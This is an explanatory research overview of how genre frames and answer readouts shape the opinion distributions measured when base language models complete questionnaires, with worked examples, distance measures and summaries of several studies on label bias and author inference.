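# How document genre shapes the opinions measured in base language models

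## What happens when a base model is given a questionnaire

A language model takes a piece of text and computes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) coming next. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of documents to give high probability to the token that actually comes next. A model with only this training is a *base model*. Further training on instructions, dialogues or reasoning problems turns it into a *post-trained model*, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude.

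Researchers give opinion questionnaires to both base and post-trained models, some to learn whose views a model reproduces and others to find a cheap substitute for human respondents. Base models have a good record as substitutes. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) scored models on transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. The base model predicted people's responses better than its post-trained version in almost every direct comparison.

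A post-trained model has learned to treat a question as a user's turn and reply to it, but a base model has not. It continues with whatever tends to follow such a question in documents, which may be an answer but may equally be the next question on the form, a note to the interviewer or a table of results. Using a chat format can make things worse. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba's Qwen family, produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. The researcher therefore has to write the beginning of a document and stop where an answer would come, and any such beginning looks like some particular kind of document.

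### One item in four documents

The statement "The government should do more to reduce the gap between rich and poor" has four response options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". It appears below in four unfinished documents, where a slash marks a line break.

| Genre | Text that the model receives |
|---|---|
| Survey record | RESPONDENT 0417 / Q12. The government should do more to reduce the gap between rich and poor. / A. Strongly agree / B. Agree / C. Disagree / D. Strongly disagree / Response: |
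| Interview transcript | INTERVIEWER: The government should do more to reduce the gap between rich and poor. On this card, A is strongly agree, B is agree, C is disagree and D is strongly disagree. Which letter is closest to your view? / PARTICIPANT: |
| Forum thread | POLL: The government should do more to reduce the gap between rich and poor. / A. Strongly agree / B. Agree / C. Disagree / D. Strongly disagree / marta_k wrote: I voted |
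| Exam | SOCIAL STUDIES, PAPER 1 / Question 12. The government should do more to reduce the gap between rich and poor. / A. Strongly agree / B. Agree / C. Disagree / D. Strongly disagree / Answer: |

Every row has the same statement and the same options, with the same order and letters, and in every row a letter could come next. The rows differ in their *genre frame*, the text around the item that makes it look like part of one kind of document. Changing the genre frame also changes the *implied author*, the person or process that would produce the next words. Each row shows only one *template*, which is one exact wording and layout. The survey record, for example, could have a different respondent number or none.

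### Two ways to read off an answer

At the end of a template, the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Researchers use two main kinds of *readout* to convert these probabilities into a distribution over four opinions.

The first readout uses the probabilities of the option labels. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, applied it to 1,498 questions from Pew Research polls, and Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, describe it as the de facto standard. The researcher runs the model once on the template, takes the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token, and divides each by their sum. Suppose the survey record gives the four letters 0.12, 0.24, 0.18 and 0.06. These add up to 0.60, so dividing by the sum gives 0.20, 0.40, 0.30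 and 0.10. These four results are the *measured position* under this frame and readout.

Letters are convenient because each is a single token. The option texts would work less well because "Strongly agree" and "Strongly disagree" begin with the same word, so the first token would not distinguish the two ends of the scale. Spacing matters even with short labels. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, a study of how models pick random numbers, points out that most tokenisers treat the same answer with and without a leading space as different tokens, with very different probabilities. Ansari adds the probabilities of both forms.

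Dividing by the sum also discards the total probability the model gave to the letters. In the example, the letters had 60% of the probability, and the rest went to other continuations. If they had had 0.6%, in the same proportions, the measured position would have been the same, though the model would almost never have written a letter. Ansari calls this sum the valid mass and leaves out of the main analysis any case where it falls below 0.10. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), which compares base and post-trained models as predictors of human moves in economic games, uses a stricter rule. It excludes a pair of models from a family of games if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the permitted moves. The prompts ended in a fragment of structured data, with the field for the decision left open. Replacing that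 ending with looser wording reduced the share on permitted moves in base models from about 90% to below 10%.

The second readout classifies text that the model writes freely. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) gave three base models an interview transcript that ended after the participant's name and didn't show the answer options. They drew 100 continuations for each question, and a second language model assigned each one to a survey option or marked it unusable. The distribution is the count of usable answers for each option. Between 79% and 87% of continuations were usable, depending on the base model.

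Having the model write out its answers and then classifying them takes more work and adds two sources of error. The first is chance: with 82 usable answers and a true share of 40%, the measured share will typically be off by about five percentage points. The second is the classifier, which agreed with a member of the research team on 74% of the 200 responses they both coded. The advantage is that the model can answer in words that fit the document instead of choosing a letter.

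The choice of readout can change the result considerably. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods for predicting individual people's survey answers with post-trained models. On three election surveys, forcing the model to write one of the listed options scored 0.15 to 0.24 higher than reading first-token probabilities, on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. Results also differed by readout for Qwen3-14B Base, one of the three base models in Grief-Albert and colleagues' study. It came clearly closer to the human answers than an even split across the options when it wrote freely, but did hardly better than the even split when they read its label probabilities. They suspect a bias toward certain positions in the list. But the label prompt also ended differently, so the document had changed along with the readout.

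### Measuring how far apart two answers are

Once each template has yielded a distribution, a number is needed for the gap between two of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that three of the templates gave these results:

| Template | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey record | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Interview transcript | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
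| Forum thread | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences, option by option:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|

The distance between the survey record and the interview transcript is ½ (0.20 + 0.20 + 0 + 0) = 0.20. The distance between the survey record and the forum thread is also ½ (0 + 0.20 + 0 + 0.20) = 0.20. In each case, one fifth of the probability sits on a different option. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common.

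But the two changes are hardly alike. In the interview, a fifth of the probability moved from "agree" to "strongly agree", the option next door. In the forum thread it moved from "agree" to "strongly disagree", two places along and across the middle of the scale. *Wasserstein distance* takes this into account by multiplying the probability that moves by the number of places it travels, along the cheapest route. For ordered options the formula compares running totals:

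W(P, Q) = Σ |(P(1) + … + P(i)) − (Q(1) + … + Q(i))|, with i going from the first option to the last but one

The running totals are 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90 for the survey record; 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 for the interview; and 0.20, 0.40 and 0.70 for the forum thread. Adding up the differences between these totals gives a distance from the survey record of 0.20 for the interview and 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 for the forum thread, which is twice as far.

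Santurkar and colleagues chose Wasserstein distance for this reason, since poll options mostly form a scale. For options with no order, such as candidates in an election, total variation is the natural choice. Ahnert and colleagues use both measures and choose between them on this basis. Published values may not be directly comparable, because Santurkar and colleagues divide by the largest possible distance, which is 3 for four options, so that 0.40 becomes 0.13, while Grief-Albert and colleagues leave the distance undivided. Both measures give the same value for a shift of 0.20 towards agreement and one of 0.20 towards disagreement, so a report on opinions has to print the distributions as well.

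### A worked example with a small base model

QSTN is a software toolkit for giving questionnaires to language models. It handled only post-trained models when Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) presented it in *QSTN*, and support for base models came later. Its *Guide* to base models demonstrates the whole procedure on a deliberately harmless question, using Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 0.6 billion parameters and is tiny by current standards.

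The prompt introduces a short preference survey, asks what "you" would most enjoy doing on a quiet afternoon, and ends after listing four options: reading a book (A), going for a walk (B), cooking (C) and listening to music (D). The model added a full stop, wrote "Each option is answered by a percentage", and continued in the same vein until it reached the length limit. This output is useless as an answer, but it is a sensible continuation of the prompt, because a text that introduces a survey and lists its options may well go on to describe the results.

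The guide then adds the line "Answer: (" at the end, and the model writes "A". A third version ends with "Participant response: <<", like an experiment transcript, and the model again writes "A". The question and options are the same in every version, so the ending determines whether a letter is a likely next token.

Finally, the guide reads the label probabilities and gets 0.658 for A, 0.227 for B, 0.054 for C and 0.061 for D. Its code computes these from the original prompt, which has no answer cue, rather than from the one ending in "Answer: (", and restricts the output to the four labels. The figures therefore give the relative probabilities of the letters at a point where the model, when unrestricted, wrote about percentages. They add up to 1 because the software rescaled them. The guide does not print how much probability the letters held before that, so readers can't tell whether any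 letter was a plausible continuation, which is the valid-mass problem.

These probabilities also don't show that the model prefers reading. "Read a book" is labelled A and listed first, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that small models strongly favour "A" whatever it stands for. A first check would be to move "Read a book" to D and run the prompt again. If A still had a probability of 0.658 when it stood for "Listen to music", the letter would explain the result. The guide shows only one order, which is reasonable for a software tutorial.

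### Why the document matters for comparisons

Much of the interest in base models comes from comparing them with their post-trained versions to see how post-training changed the opinions. These comparisons often change the document as well as the model. Grief-Albert and colleagues gave their base models the interview transcript described above, but instructed the post-trained versions to simulate a survey participant and, where no demographic group was specified, to "reflect the full range of American opinion". Averaged over all conditions, the total variation distance from human answers was 0.263 for Qwen3-14B Base and 0.458 for the post-trained Qwen3-14B. The researchers attributed the gap to post-training, which made the generated answers far more alike. Post-training probably explains a large part of the gap, but the study can't show how large, because the two versions were also given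 different prompts.

Studies outside opinion research also prompt base and instruction-tuned models differently. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) gave instruction-tuned models a direct question and base models a statement to complete. *Steering grids* acknowledges that its comparison "conflates post-training with chat-template handling". A chat template is the set of markers that divides a conversation into turns.

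Changing the format of a prompt can change a model's answer even when its weights stay the same. Ansari asked the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B for a random integer between 1 and 30. In an ordinary chat turn, the most likely answer was 12, with a probability of 0.807. When the reply already began with "Answer: ", the most likely answer was 15, with a probability of 0.993. A random number is not an opinion, but a study that had compared a base model with only one of these versions would have attributed the result to post-training. Ansari compares base models only with the second version, because the answer then has to begin at the same place for both models.

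Shapira and colleagues went further and crossed the two factors, with 120 pairs of models and 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion and other repeated games. With each model in its usual format, the base model predicted people better in 213 comparisons and the post-trained one in 22, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. When both received the same plain text the ratio was 5.0 to 1, and when both received the chat template, 5.3 to 1. They conclude that the advantage lies in the weights. For its direction that seems right. Yet the ratio roughly halved once the format was equal, and so the size of the published advantage depends on the format too. (These are counts of wins, which do not measure how much better the winner was, and a different set of pairs may pass the 80% filter under each format.)

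Giving base and instruction-tuned models identical text does not guarantee a fair comparison. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) deliberately used the same prompt for both, then reran its 21 instruction-tuned models in their own formats in case the shared prompt had put them at a disadvantage. Binz and colleagues, however, found that instruction-tuned models predicted human behaviour worse with their default chat template than without it. So if a base model mostly agrees that the government should do more about the gap between rich and poor when the item appears in an interview transcript, and its post-trained version strongly agrees in a chat window, the difference could come from the training or from the document. Separating the two takes at least one more run, with either the base model on a different document or the post-trained model on the interview transcript.

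## How a genre cue changes the answer

The four documents that contain the item about rich and poor give different clues about their origin. A heading like "RESPONDENT 0417" occurs almost only in survey files, so the letter after "Response:" is probably the choice of a member of the public. Under the heading "SOCIAL STUDIES, PAPER 1", the letter more likely comes from an answer key. On one widely held account, genre effects arise because the frame changes which authors are probable, and different authors give different answers.

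### A weighted average over possible authors

The account fits in one line:

p(answer | item, genre) = Σ p(author | item, genre) × p(answer | author, item, genre)

The sum runs over every author who might have produced the document, and the vertical bar means "given". Each author's weight is the probability of that author given the text so far. This weight is multiplied by the probability that the author would give the answer in question. "Author" broadly means the implied author, so an answer key counts as one.

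This invented example, including its weights, has only three kinds of author. The probability of agreeing with the item, strongly or otherwise, is 0.60 for survey respondents, 0.75 for forum regulars, and 0.50 for an answer key, since an opinion has no correct answer.

| Genre | Weight of survey respondents | Weight of forum regulars | Weight of answer key | Resulting agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
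| Survey record | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.605 |
| Forum thread | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.7225 |
| Exam | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.535 |

The sum for the survey record is 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.605. Agreement in the forum thread is almost 12 percentage points higher. Each kind of author agrees at the same rate in every document, so the difference comes entirely from the weights.

Under Bayes' rule, an author's weight is proportional to how common that kind of author is in the training text, multiplied by how likely such an author is to write the words on the page. Those words include the item itself, so the weights depend on the item as well as the genre. For example, someone who starts a forum poll about the income gap has chosen to raise the subject, while a survey respondent has only answered a pollster's question.

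### Who answers, and what the same author says

Real people don't agree at the same rate everywhere. Someone who ticks "agree" on a private form may take a harder line under a username that other regulars recognise. A genre effect can therefore have two parts. Write w for an author's weight and r for the rate at which that author agrees, with S for the survey record and F for the forum thread:

forum − survey = Σ (w_F − w_S) × r_S + Σ w_F × (r_F − r_S)

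The left sum measures the change in who answers, and the right sum measures the change in what the same author says in the new setting. Demographers use this kind of split to compare death rates in two populations with different age structures.

Suppose that survey respondents would agree at a rate of 0.70 in a forum, that regulars agree at 0.85 in the forum but 0.75 on a survey form, and that the answer key stays at 0.50. Agreement in the forum thread rises to 0.8175, which is 0.2125 above the survey record. Of this difference, 0.1175 comes from who answers and 0.095 from the setting. The split depends a little on the order of the calculation. Using the forum's agreement rates to calculate the effect of who answers, and the survey's weights to calculate the effect of the setting, gives 0.1225 and 0.09.

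A forum frame can change the measured opinions by changing who is likely to be writing, or by changing what the same person would say in that setting. If the gap between a forum document and another genre comes mostly from the first effect, describing the same person in both documents should remove most of it. If it comes from the setting, the gap should remain, and a different remedy is needed.

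A researcher sees only the total agreement, however, and can't tell how it divides among kinds of author. An agreement of 0.7225 could come from the mixture in the table or from one kind of author who agrees at that rate. The formula holds for any set of authors because it follows from the rules of probability. It is a claim about language models only if we also assume that a model's predictions depend on something like an author.

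If that assumption is right, answers within one document should be consistent with each other, which can be tested. Suppose half of all authors agree with everything a left-wing party proposes and the other half with nothing it proposes. The probability of agreement with any single item is then 0.50. But once a document contains one "agree", the next answer should almost certainly be "agree" too, because the first shows which half the author belongs to. A model that had learned only a separate average for each item would stay at 0.50.

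### Why predicting text involves its author

Andreas (2022) built a small experiment along these lines in *Language Models as Agent Models*. The argument behind it is that documents on the web contradict each other because their authors disagree, but a single document contradicts itself much less. A model that has processed half a document will therefore predict the rest better if its internal state carries some information about the author. Andreas claims that language models sometimes form partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these affect the text they generate.

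Andreas imagined an encyclopedia with three kinds of contributor in equal numbers. One kind believes a set of statements A, another believes a set B, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without marking who wrote them, and trained a small recurrent network to predict the text. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% fitted an A contributor, 33% a B contributor and 36% only the third kind. The network thus reproduced the mix of contributors, and most of its articles were consistent with either A or B alone.

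The network's internal state also held information about the article's contributor, as the argument requires. A simple classifier that read this state at the fifth token identified the contributor in 98% of new articles. When Andreas started the network from the average state for A articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time, which shows that the network uses this information.

The network as a whole holds neither set of beliefs. Andreas draws the same conclusion for real models: where the authors of the training text disagree, there is no reason to expect the model to have a belief of its own, only beliefs that belong to whichever author the context implies. (Some researchers go further and hold that every context induces a perspective.)

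Evidence from natural language is less clear-cut. Andreas recounts an experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its neurons separated positive from negative reviews with 92% accuracy, although the network had never received the star ratings. Fixing that neuron's value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote. The network was a pure text predictor, like a base model, but a reviewer's attitude to a product is much simpler than a political outlook.

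Andreas's samples come from text-davinci-002, an early post-trained model. When the prompt described a character called Pat as a physicist, the model had Pat predict that a bowling ball and a leaf would fall at the same rate in a vacuum. When Pat was instead described as someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the bowling ball would land first, but then added that this was incorrect. In another sample, the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother's death, yet their mother always made it for them as a child. Andreas takes such failures to show that real models infer authors much less cleanly than the toy network does.

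He also notes that a continuation has no fixed author at the start. Each token the model samples adds information about the writer. Label probabilities give the weighted average over possible writers directly, whereas a freely written answer may open with "Well, I run a small business", which shifts the weights before any opinion appears. A hundred such continuations are therefore more like interviews with a hundred different people than a hundred answers from one person.

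Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a recent version of the same idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, and claim no originality for it. They argue that a model becomes good at prediction during pretraining partly by learning to simulate the many characters in its training text, which they call personas. Predicting a forum discussion, for example, means simulating its participants. In another example, the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A plausible continuation depends on what each character wants and on what the story's implicit author is trying to do. Given a text, they write, a pretrained model implicitly maintains a distribution over hypotheses about its context, including "what sort of author wrote" it, and the probabilities in this distribution are the weights in the formula.

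Post-training, on this account, selects and refines one persona, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues report an experiment that shows why results for post-trained models may not carry over to base models. A user's message described a coin toss to decide between two tasks, a dice problem of a kind that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and a plan to poison a city's water. The text stopped just before the result of the toss, so the model was continuing the user's message, not writing its own reply. The post-trained model gave "heads", which led to the dice problem, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants, the base model typically gave each outcome about half the probability. One explanation they consider is that the Assistant's traits leak into text the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. If so, a post-trained model continuing a forum thread may not take on the persona of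 a forum regular as fully as a base model does.

Most of their evidence concerns assistants, and they say they are unsure how complete their account is. For base models, their account is better read as a hypothesis about what pretraining produces than as a finding about questionnaires.

### Evidence that source cues steer base models

The account predicts that naming a source at the top of a document will change what a base model writes next. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* while developing a training method called MeCo. They put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. They compared the resulting model with a standard one trained without the domains.

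The MeCo researchers sampled 4,096 short texts from each 1.6-billion-parameter model, once after a start token alone and once after "en.wikipedia.org", and scored them with an automatic toxicity classifier. The Wikipedia cue lowered average toxicity in both models. As expected, it worked better in the MeCo model, which was trained on documents labelled with their web addresses. The standard model is more informative here because it was trained without those labels, as ordinary base models are. It must have learned what the address implies from documents that happen to mention it.

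This result may not carry over to opinions. When nothing follows the cue, it affects the topic of the text as well as who seems to be writing, and encyclopedia topics may attract less abuse, whereas a questionnaire item holds the topic fixed. Gao and colleagues also tried made-up addresses suited to ten benchmark tasks, such as www.factquizmaster.com for a science quiz. These raised the MeCo model's average score from 56.7% to 57.2%, but the standard model's only from 55.7% to 55.8%. A bare address may therefore do very little in a model trained without labels when the question already narrows the possible answers.

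The choice of source can matter more in models trained with source addresses than in models trained without them. Without worked examples in the prompt, the MeCo model answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly after the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% of the same questions after the address of the message board 4chan. The trivia site's address may make authors who know the answer more probable.

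Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, used labels that are closer to genre. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter base models with various labels, including one for each document's topic and format, such as "personal blog" or "knowledge article". They also trained a model with web addresses as labels, and its continuation of "Paris is known for" changed with the address. With the address of a medical news site, it wrote about medical excellence; with that of the *New York Times*, it wrote a numbered list of plain facts; and with Reddit's, it wrote about nightlife and cinema in a chatty voice.

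The Paris examples exaggerate the effect, because Fan and colleagues used a method that amplifies the label's influence. The method takes the difference between the model's scores for each next token with and without the label, multiplies it by a factor γ, and adds it to the scores without the label. A γ of 1 is ordinary prompting. They show what larger values do with the opening "Julius Caesar was assassinated because", labelled as a personal blog on fashion and beauty:

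| γ | Reason given for the assassination |
|---|---|
| 1 | His assassins feared a threat to their power (the text then turns to Roman clothing) |
| 2 | His taste in makeup |
| 4 | He wore too much jewelry |

At ordinary strength, the label changed the subject of the next sentence but not the answer. This result rests on one sample at each strength, and the question was about a fact, on which authors mostly agree. Still, it is a useful warning that a text can adopt a genre's style without changing the answer.

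### Inferring the source without a label

Ordinary pretraining removes labels, so a base model has to work out the source from the text. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training*, write this down formally. For a prompt x, a continuation y and a hidden source G,

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, G) p(G | x) dG

This is the author formula with G in place of the author and an integral in place of the sum. The term p(G | x) is the probability of each source given the prompt. When a label j accompanies the training text, the model can learn to predict text given each label without learning to infer the label. At test time there is no label, so the model must infer it, and p(y | x) becomes an average over labels weighted by p(j | x), which the model has been trained less to estimate.

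To test this, the researchers generated strings of symbols from artificial grammars. They built each grammar by making five choices, each between two sets of rules, so there were 32 possible grammars. They trained some models with labels on half of the strings and others with no labels. They then gave every model the opening of an unlabeled string and checked whether it could complete the string grammatically.

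| Labels in training | Success after 5 symbols | After 10 symbols | After 25 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 |
| Three of the five choices | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 |
| All five choices | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 |

Classifiers applied to the models' internal states showed the same pattern. After five symbols, those of the model trained without labels contained usable information about the source, but those of the models trained with three or five labels did not. By 50 or 100 symbols, this difference had mostly disappeared.

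This is mildly encouraging for questionnaires, because ordinary base models resemble the models in the top row. Both have had to identify sources from the text alone, and the models in this artificial world could do it from a short opening. The result also suggests treating the length of a frame as part of the experiment. A one-line heading may leave several sources plausible, and the measured position is then an average over them. A page of earlier answers in the same layout would rule out more sources, but it would also reveal more about the particular respondent.

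### Political content in the training data

The formula also needs to include what each kind of author thinks. If forum posts and survey answers in the training data took the same side in the same proportions, changing the weights between them would not change the answer. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring these proportions.

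Researchers sampled between about 175,000 and 474,000 documents from each of four pretraining corpora and classified them with language models. On average, 5.4% of the documents were politically engaged, with 1.66 to 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The researchers also calculated each corpus's stance on eight policy issues, including an expanded welfare state and restrictive migration policy, by subtracting the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and dividing by the total of both. To measure the stances of models trained on these corpora, they used 239 statements from European voting advice websites. They tested 72 versions of each statement and sampled 30 answers per version.

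Across the eight issues, the stances in the data and the stances of the models had an average correlation of 0.88. That average covers seven pairings of a model with a dataset, three of which involve post-trained models. The four base-model pairings are weaker, with an average of about 0.84:

| Base model | Pretraining data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Dolma 3 | 0.92 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 |
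| Falcon2 11B | RefinedWeb | 0.88 |
| Pythia 12B | The Pile | 0.66 (not statistically significant) |

Pythia gave many invalid answers, and base models in general showed weaker stances. Ceron and colleagues attributed this to the models' inability to follow the instructions.

The study gives only hints about whether political stance varies by genre. In RefinedWeb, 1.34% of documents came from left-leaning news outlets and 0.22% from right-leaning ones, but this comparison is within a single genre. The data used to post-train OLMo 3, which consists largely of dialogues with an assistant, gives a stronger hint. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.28 to 1 in one dataset and 4.46 to 1 in another, well above the ratio in any of the pretraining corpora. So at least one kind of document differs politically from web text in general, although developers assemble this kind on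 purpose.

These figures don't separate forum threads from survey records or exams. The classifier that Fan and colleagues used to label their documents could do so, since it distinguishes 24 formats. Running it alongside a stance classifier would give a table of formats by issues, which could supply rough values for the formula.

Ceron and colleagues call their result associative, and even a very high correlation would not establish the mechanism. Each correlation is calculated from eight points. The four corpora also have very similar stances, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's answers would match a corpus it had never trained on nearly as well as its own. Most importantly, the study compares averages over whole corpora. A model that had learned only the average position on each issue, with no sensitivity to authors, would produce the same correlation as one that weighs authors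 by genre.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training two small models on the same corpus, except that in one copy the forum posts take the opposite side on the income gap. If models weigh authors by genre, the two should give very different answers in a forum thread and similar ones in a survey record. If they only absorb averages, their answers should differ by about the same amount in both genres. This should be feasible, since Gao and colleagues trained each of their 1.6-billion-parameter models in about two days on 32 processors.

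### Text without an author

Much of the text in a pretraining corpus has no single human author. Software writes server logs, and thousands of editors revise an encyclopedia. Andreas concedes in a footnote that training data includes text from automated processes with no intention behind it. When Marks and colleagues entered "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, the post-trained Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as a file that expressed no one's view about cats. It closed the quotation mark and wrote the metadata of a programming notebook, including the version number of the language.

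In a survey record, a designer wrote the question, software printed the respondent number, and the respondent supplied only the letter of the chosen answer. The next row holds a different respondent's answer. If the model continues with a table of percentages, as the small Qwen model did with the question about a quiet afternoon, the implied author is an analyst reporting on many people.

The formula still holds if "author" can mean any process that generates text, but it then explains less. Higuchi and colleagues use grammars as sources, and the mathematics works just as well for them. Gao and colleagues got the same benchmark average when they replaced each web address with a random string during training, so for that purpose the labels only had to group documents together. The Wikipedia cue, the most direct evidence from an unlabelled base model, names a source that no single person writes.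 These experiments are better evidence that a model infers a source than that it infers a person with opinions.

Copying a source's answer frequencies and simulating a person can give different results when an item is new. A source that never mentions rent control offers no frequencies to copy, but a person with known views on taxes and welfare would probably lean one way on it. Andreas gives the example of a text that calls rutabagas sentient, which a model can continue only by predicting what else such a writer would believe. Consistent answers to unfamiliar items within one document would be good evidence for a person-like author, but answers typical of the genre would not, since copying frequencies could also produce them.

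Answers alone also cannot establish how a model produces them. Two networks could give identical answers in every genre, one by representing authors and the other by storing a separate adjustment for each combination of cue and item. A mixture of authors would describe both equally well. It would even describe a model that favours the letter C after "Answer:", if the mixture included an author who likes C. Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in the internal states of post-trained models that tracks how assistant-like a character is, and found the same direction in the corresponding base models. This makes person-like representations in base models more plausible, but the work did not concern survey answers. A direct test would locate whatever distinguishes a forum regular from a survey respondent inside a base model, alter it without changing the survey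 record's text, and check whether the answer shifts to the one the model would give in the forum thread.

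## Exams and lettered question-and-answer formats

Researchers often ask language models opinion questions in a layout taken from knowledge tests. The usual template, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe it, has "Question:" followed by the question, then the options on lettered lines, then "Answer:". Several groups that study opinions, values or moral beliefs have adopted it simply as a way of asking.

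The best-known of these tests is MMLU, which Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It covers 57 subjects with questions from school exams at different levels (*Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, 2025). A typical prompt starts with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about a subject such as high school mathematics, gives a few questions with the correct letter after "Answer:", and ends with a new question and an empty "Answer:".

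Santurkar and colleagues put their Pew poll questions into this template because those questions were also multiple choice, although they noted that poll questions have no correct answer. They called the result the model's "default" opinion distribution because they had added no context to the question. But the template is itself context, and for the four base models among the nine they tested, it made the prompt the beginning of an exam paper.

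### What an exam implies about the answer

An exam question has one correct option. The letter after "Answer:" comes either from an answer key, which is always right, or from a test-taker, who may make mistakes, especially on hard questions. Neither kind of answer expresses an opinion. Solved examples above the question make an answer key more likely, while a student's name and a few wrong answers on the page would make a test-taker more likely.

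Some exams do include moral questions with a key. One MMLU question, which *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023) reproduces, describes driving very fast on a racetrack and driving very fast in the suburbs. It asks which is clearly wrong by "ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". Only the suburban driving is. The question has a right answer because it asks about a society's standards, not the reader's. (Most models of the time did little better than chance on MMLU's questions about morality and law, according to Hendrycks and colleagues.)

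In an exam frame, a model may give the *keyed answer* to an opinion item if the item resembles an exam question it has learned. If no key exists, it may give the *conventional answer*, the one a teacher would be least likely to mark wrong. Or it may have *no usable preference*, in which case each letter gets the probability it would have had after "Answer:" regardless of the option it labels. The invented figures below show each case for a four-option item, with the options ordered first from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" and then in reverse.

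| Result | A, B, C, D in the usual order | A, B, C, D with options reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyed answer ("agree") | 0.02, 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.94, 0.02 |
| Conventional answer ("agree") | 0.15, 0.55, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.55, 0.15 |
| No usable preference | 0.55, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.55, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 |

When reversing the options moves "agree" from B to C, the probability on a keyed or conventional answer of "agree" moves with it. If the model has no usable preference among the answers, the probabilities stay with the letters, so the reversal turns 75% agreement into 25%. This is *label bias*, a preference for an option's letter or place in the list whatever the option says. Distinguishing a keyed answer from a conventional one is harder, because a key usually puts almost all the probability on one option, but a strong convention could do the same.

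### The census experiment

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues published the main study of label bias in surveys in June 2023. A later revision added Llama 3, but all the models are now old. The study covers 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters. Most were base models, including GPT-2, GPT-3, Pythia and Llama 2, and the rest were post-trained models such as Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4.

The researchers used 25 questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks households about topics such as sex, schooling, health insurance and income. The questions ask for facts rather than opinions, but they have no correct answer when the prompt doesn't describe a particular person. The survey also provides answers from about 3.2 million people for comparison.

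To measure how evenly a model spread its answers over k options, they used normalised entropy:

H = −Σ p(i) log p(i) / log k

Normalized entropy is 1 for an even split and 0 when one option has all the probability. Americans divide almost evenly by sex, but most answer "no" when the census asks whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months, so the entropy of their answers is much higher for the first question. With the options in their original order, each base model's entropy was about the same for both questions. It depended mainly on the model's size, rising roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count.

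The researchers then shuffled the options while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. They ran every possible order for questions with up to six options, at most 5,000 orders for longer questions, and up to 50 for OpenAI's models, which cost money to query. They defined *A-bias* as

A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

where P(A) is the average probability of the letter A over all the orders. A model that responds only to the content of the options scores 0, because each option is labelled A equally often. With four options, an average of 0.65 gives an A-bias of 0.40, and a model that always answers "A" scores 0.75. All the models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in those with up to a few billion parameters, and about as strong in post-trained models as in base models.

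Because A always came first, the preference for A could have been a preference for the top of the list. In a further experiment with five families of models, the researchers shuffled the letters separately from the positions. Both biases appeared on most questions, but letter bias was more common. The researchers suspected that models favored "A" because it is a frequent first word in English sentences, so they replaced the label B with I, which is even more frequent. Small models then preferred I. Using letters with similar frequencies, such as R, S and N, reduced the letter bias somewhat, but the position bias grew substantially.

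The "adjusted response" is each option's probability averaged over all orders of the answer options. For base models of every size, it was close to an even split on every question. Post-trained models varied more from question to question, but all remained closer to an even split than to the US population. GPT-4 came closest to the population, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

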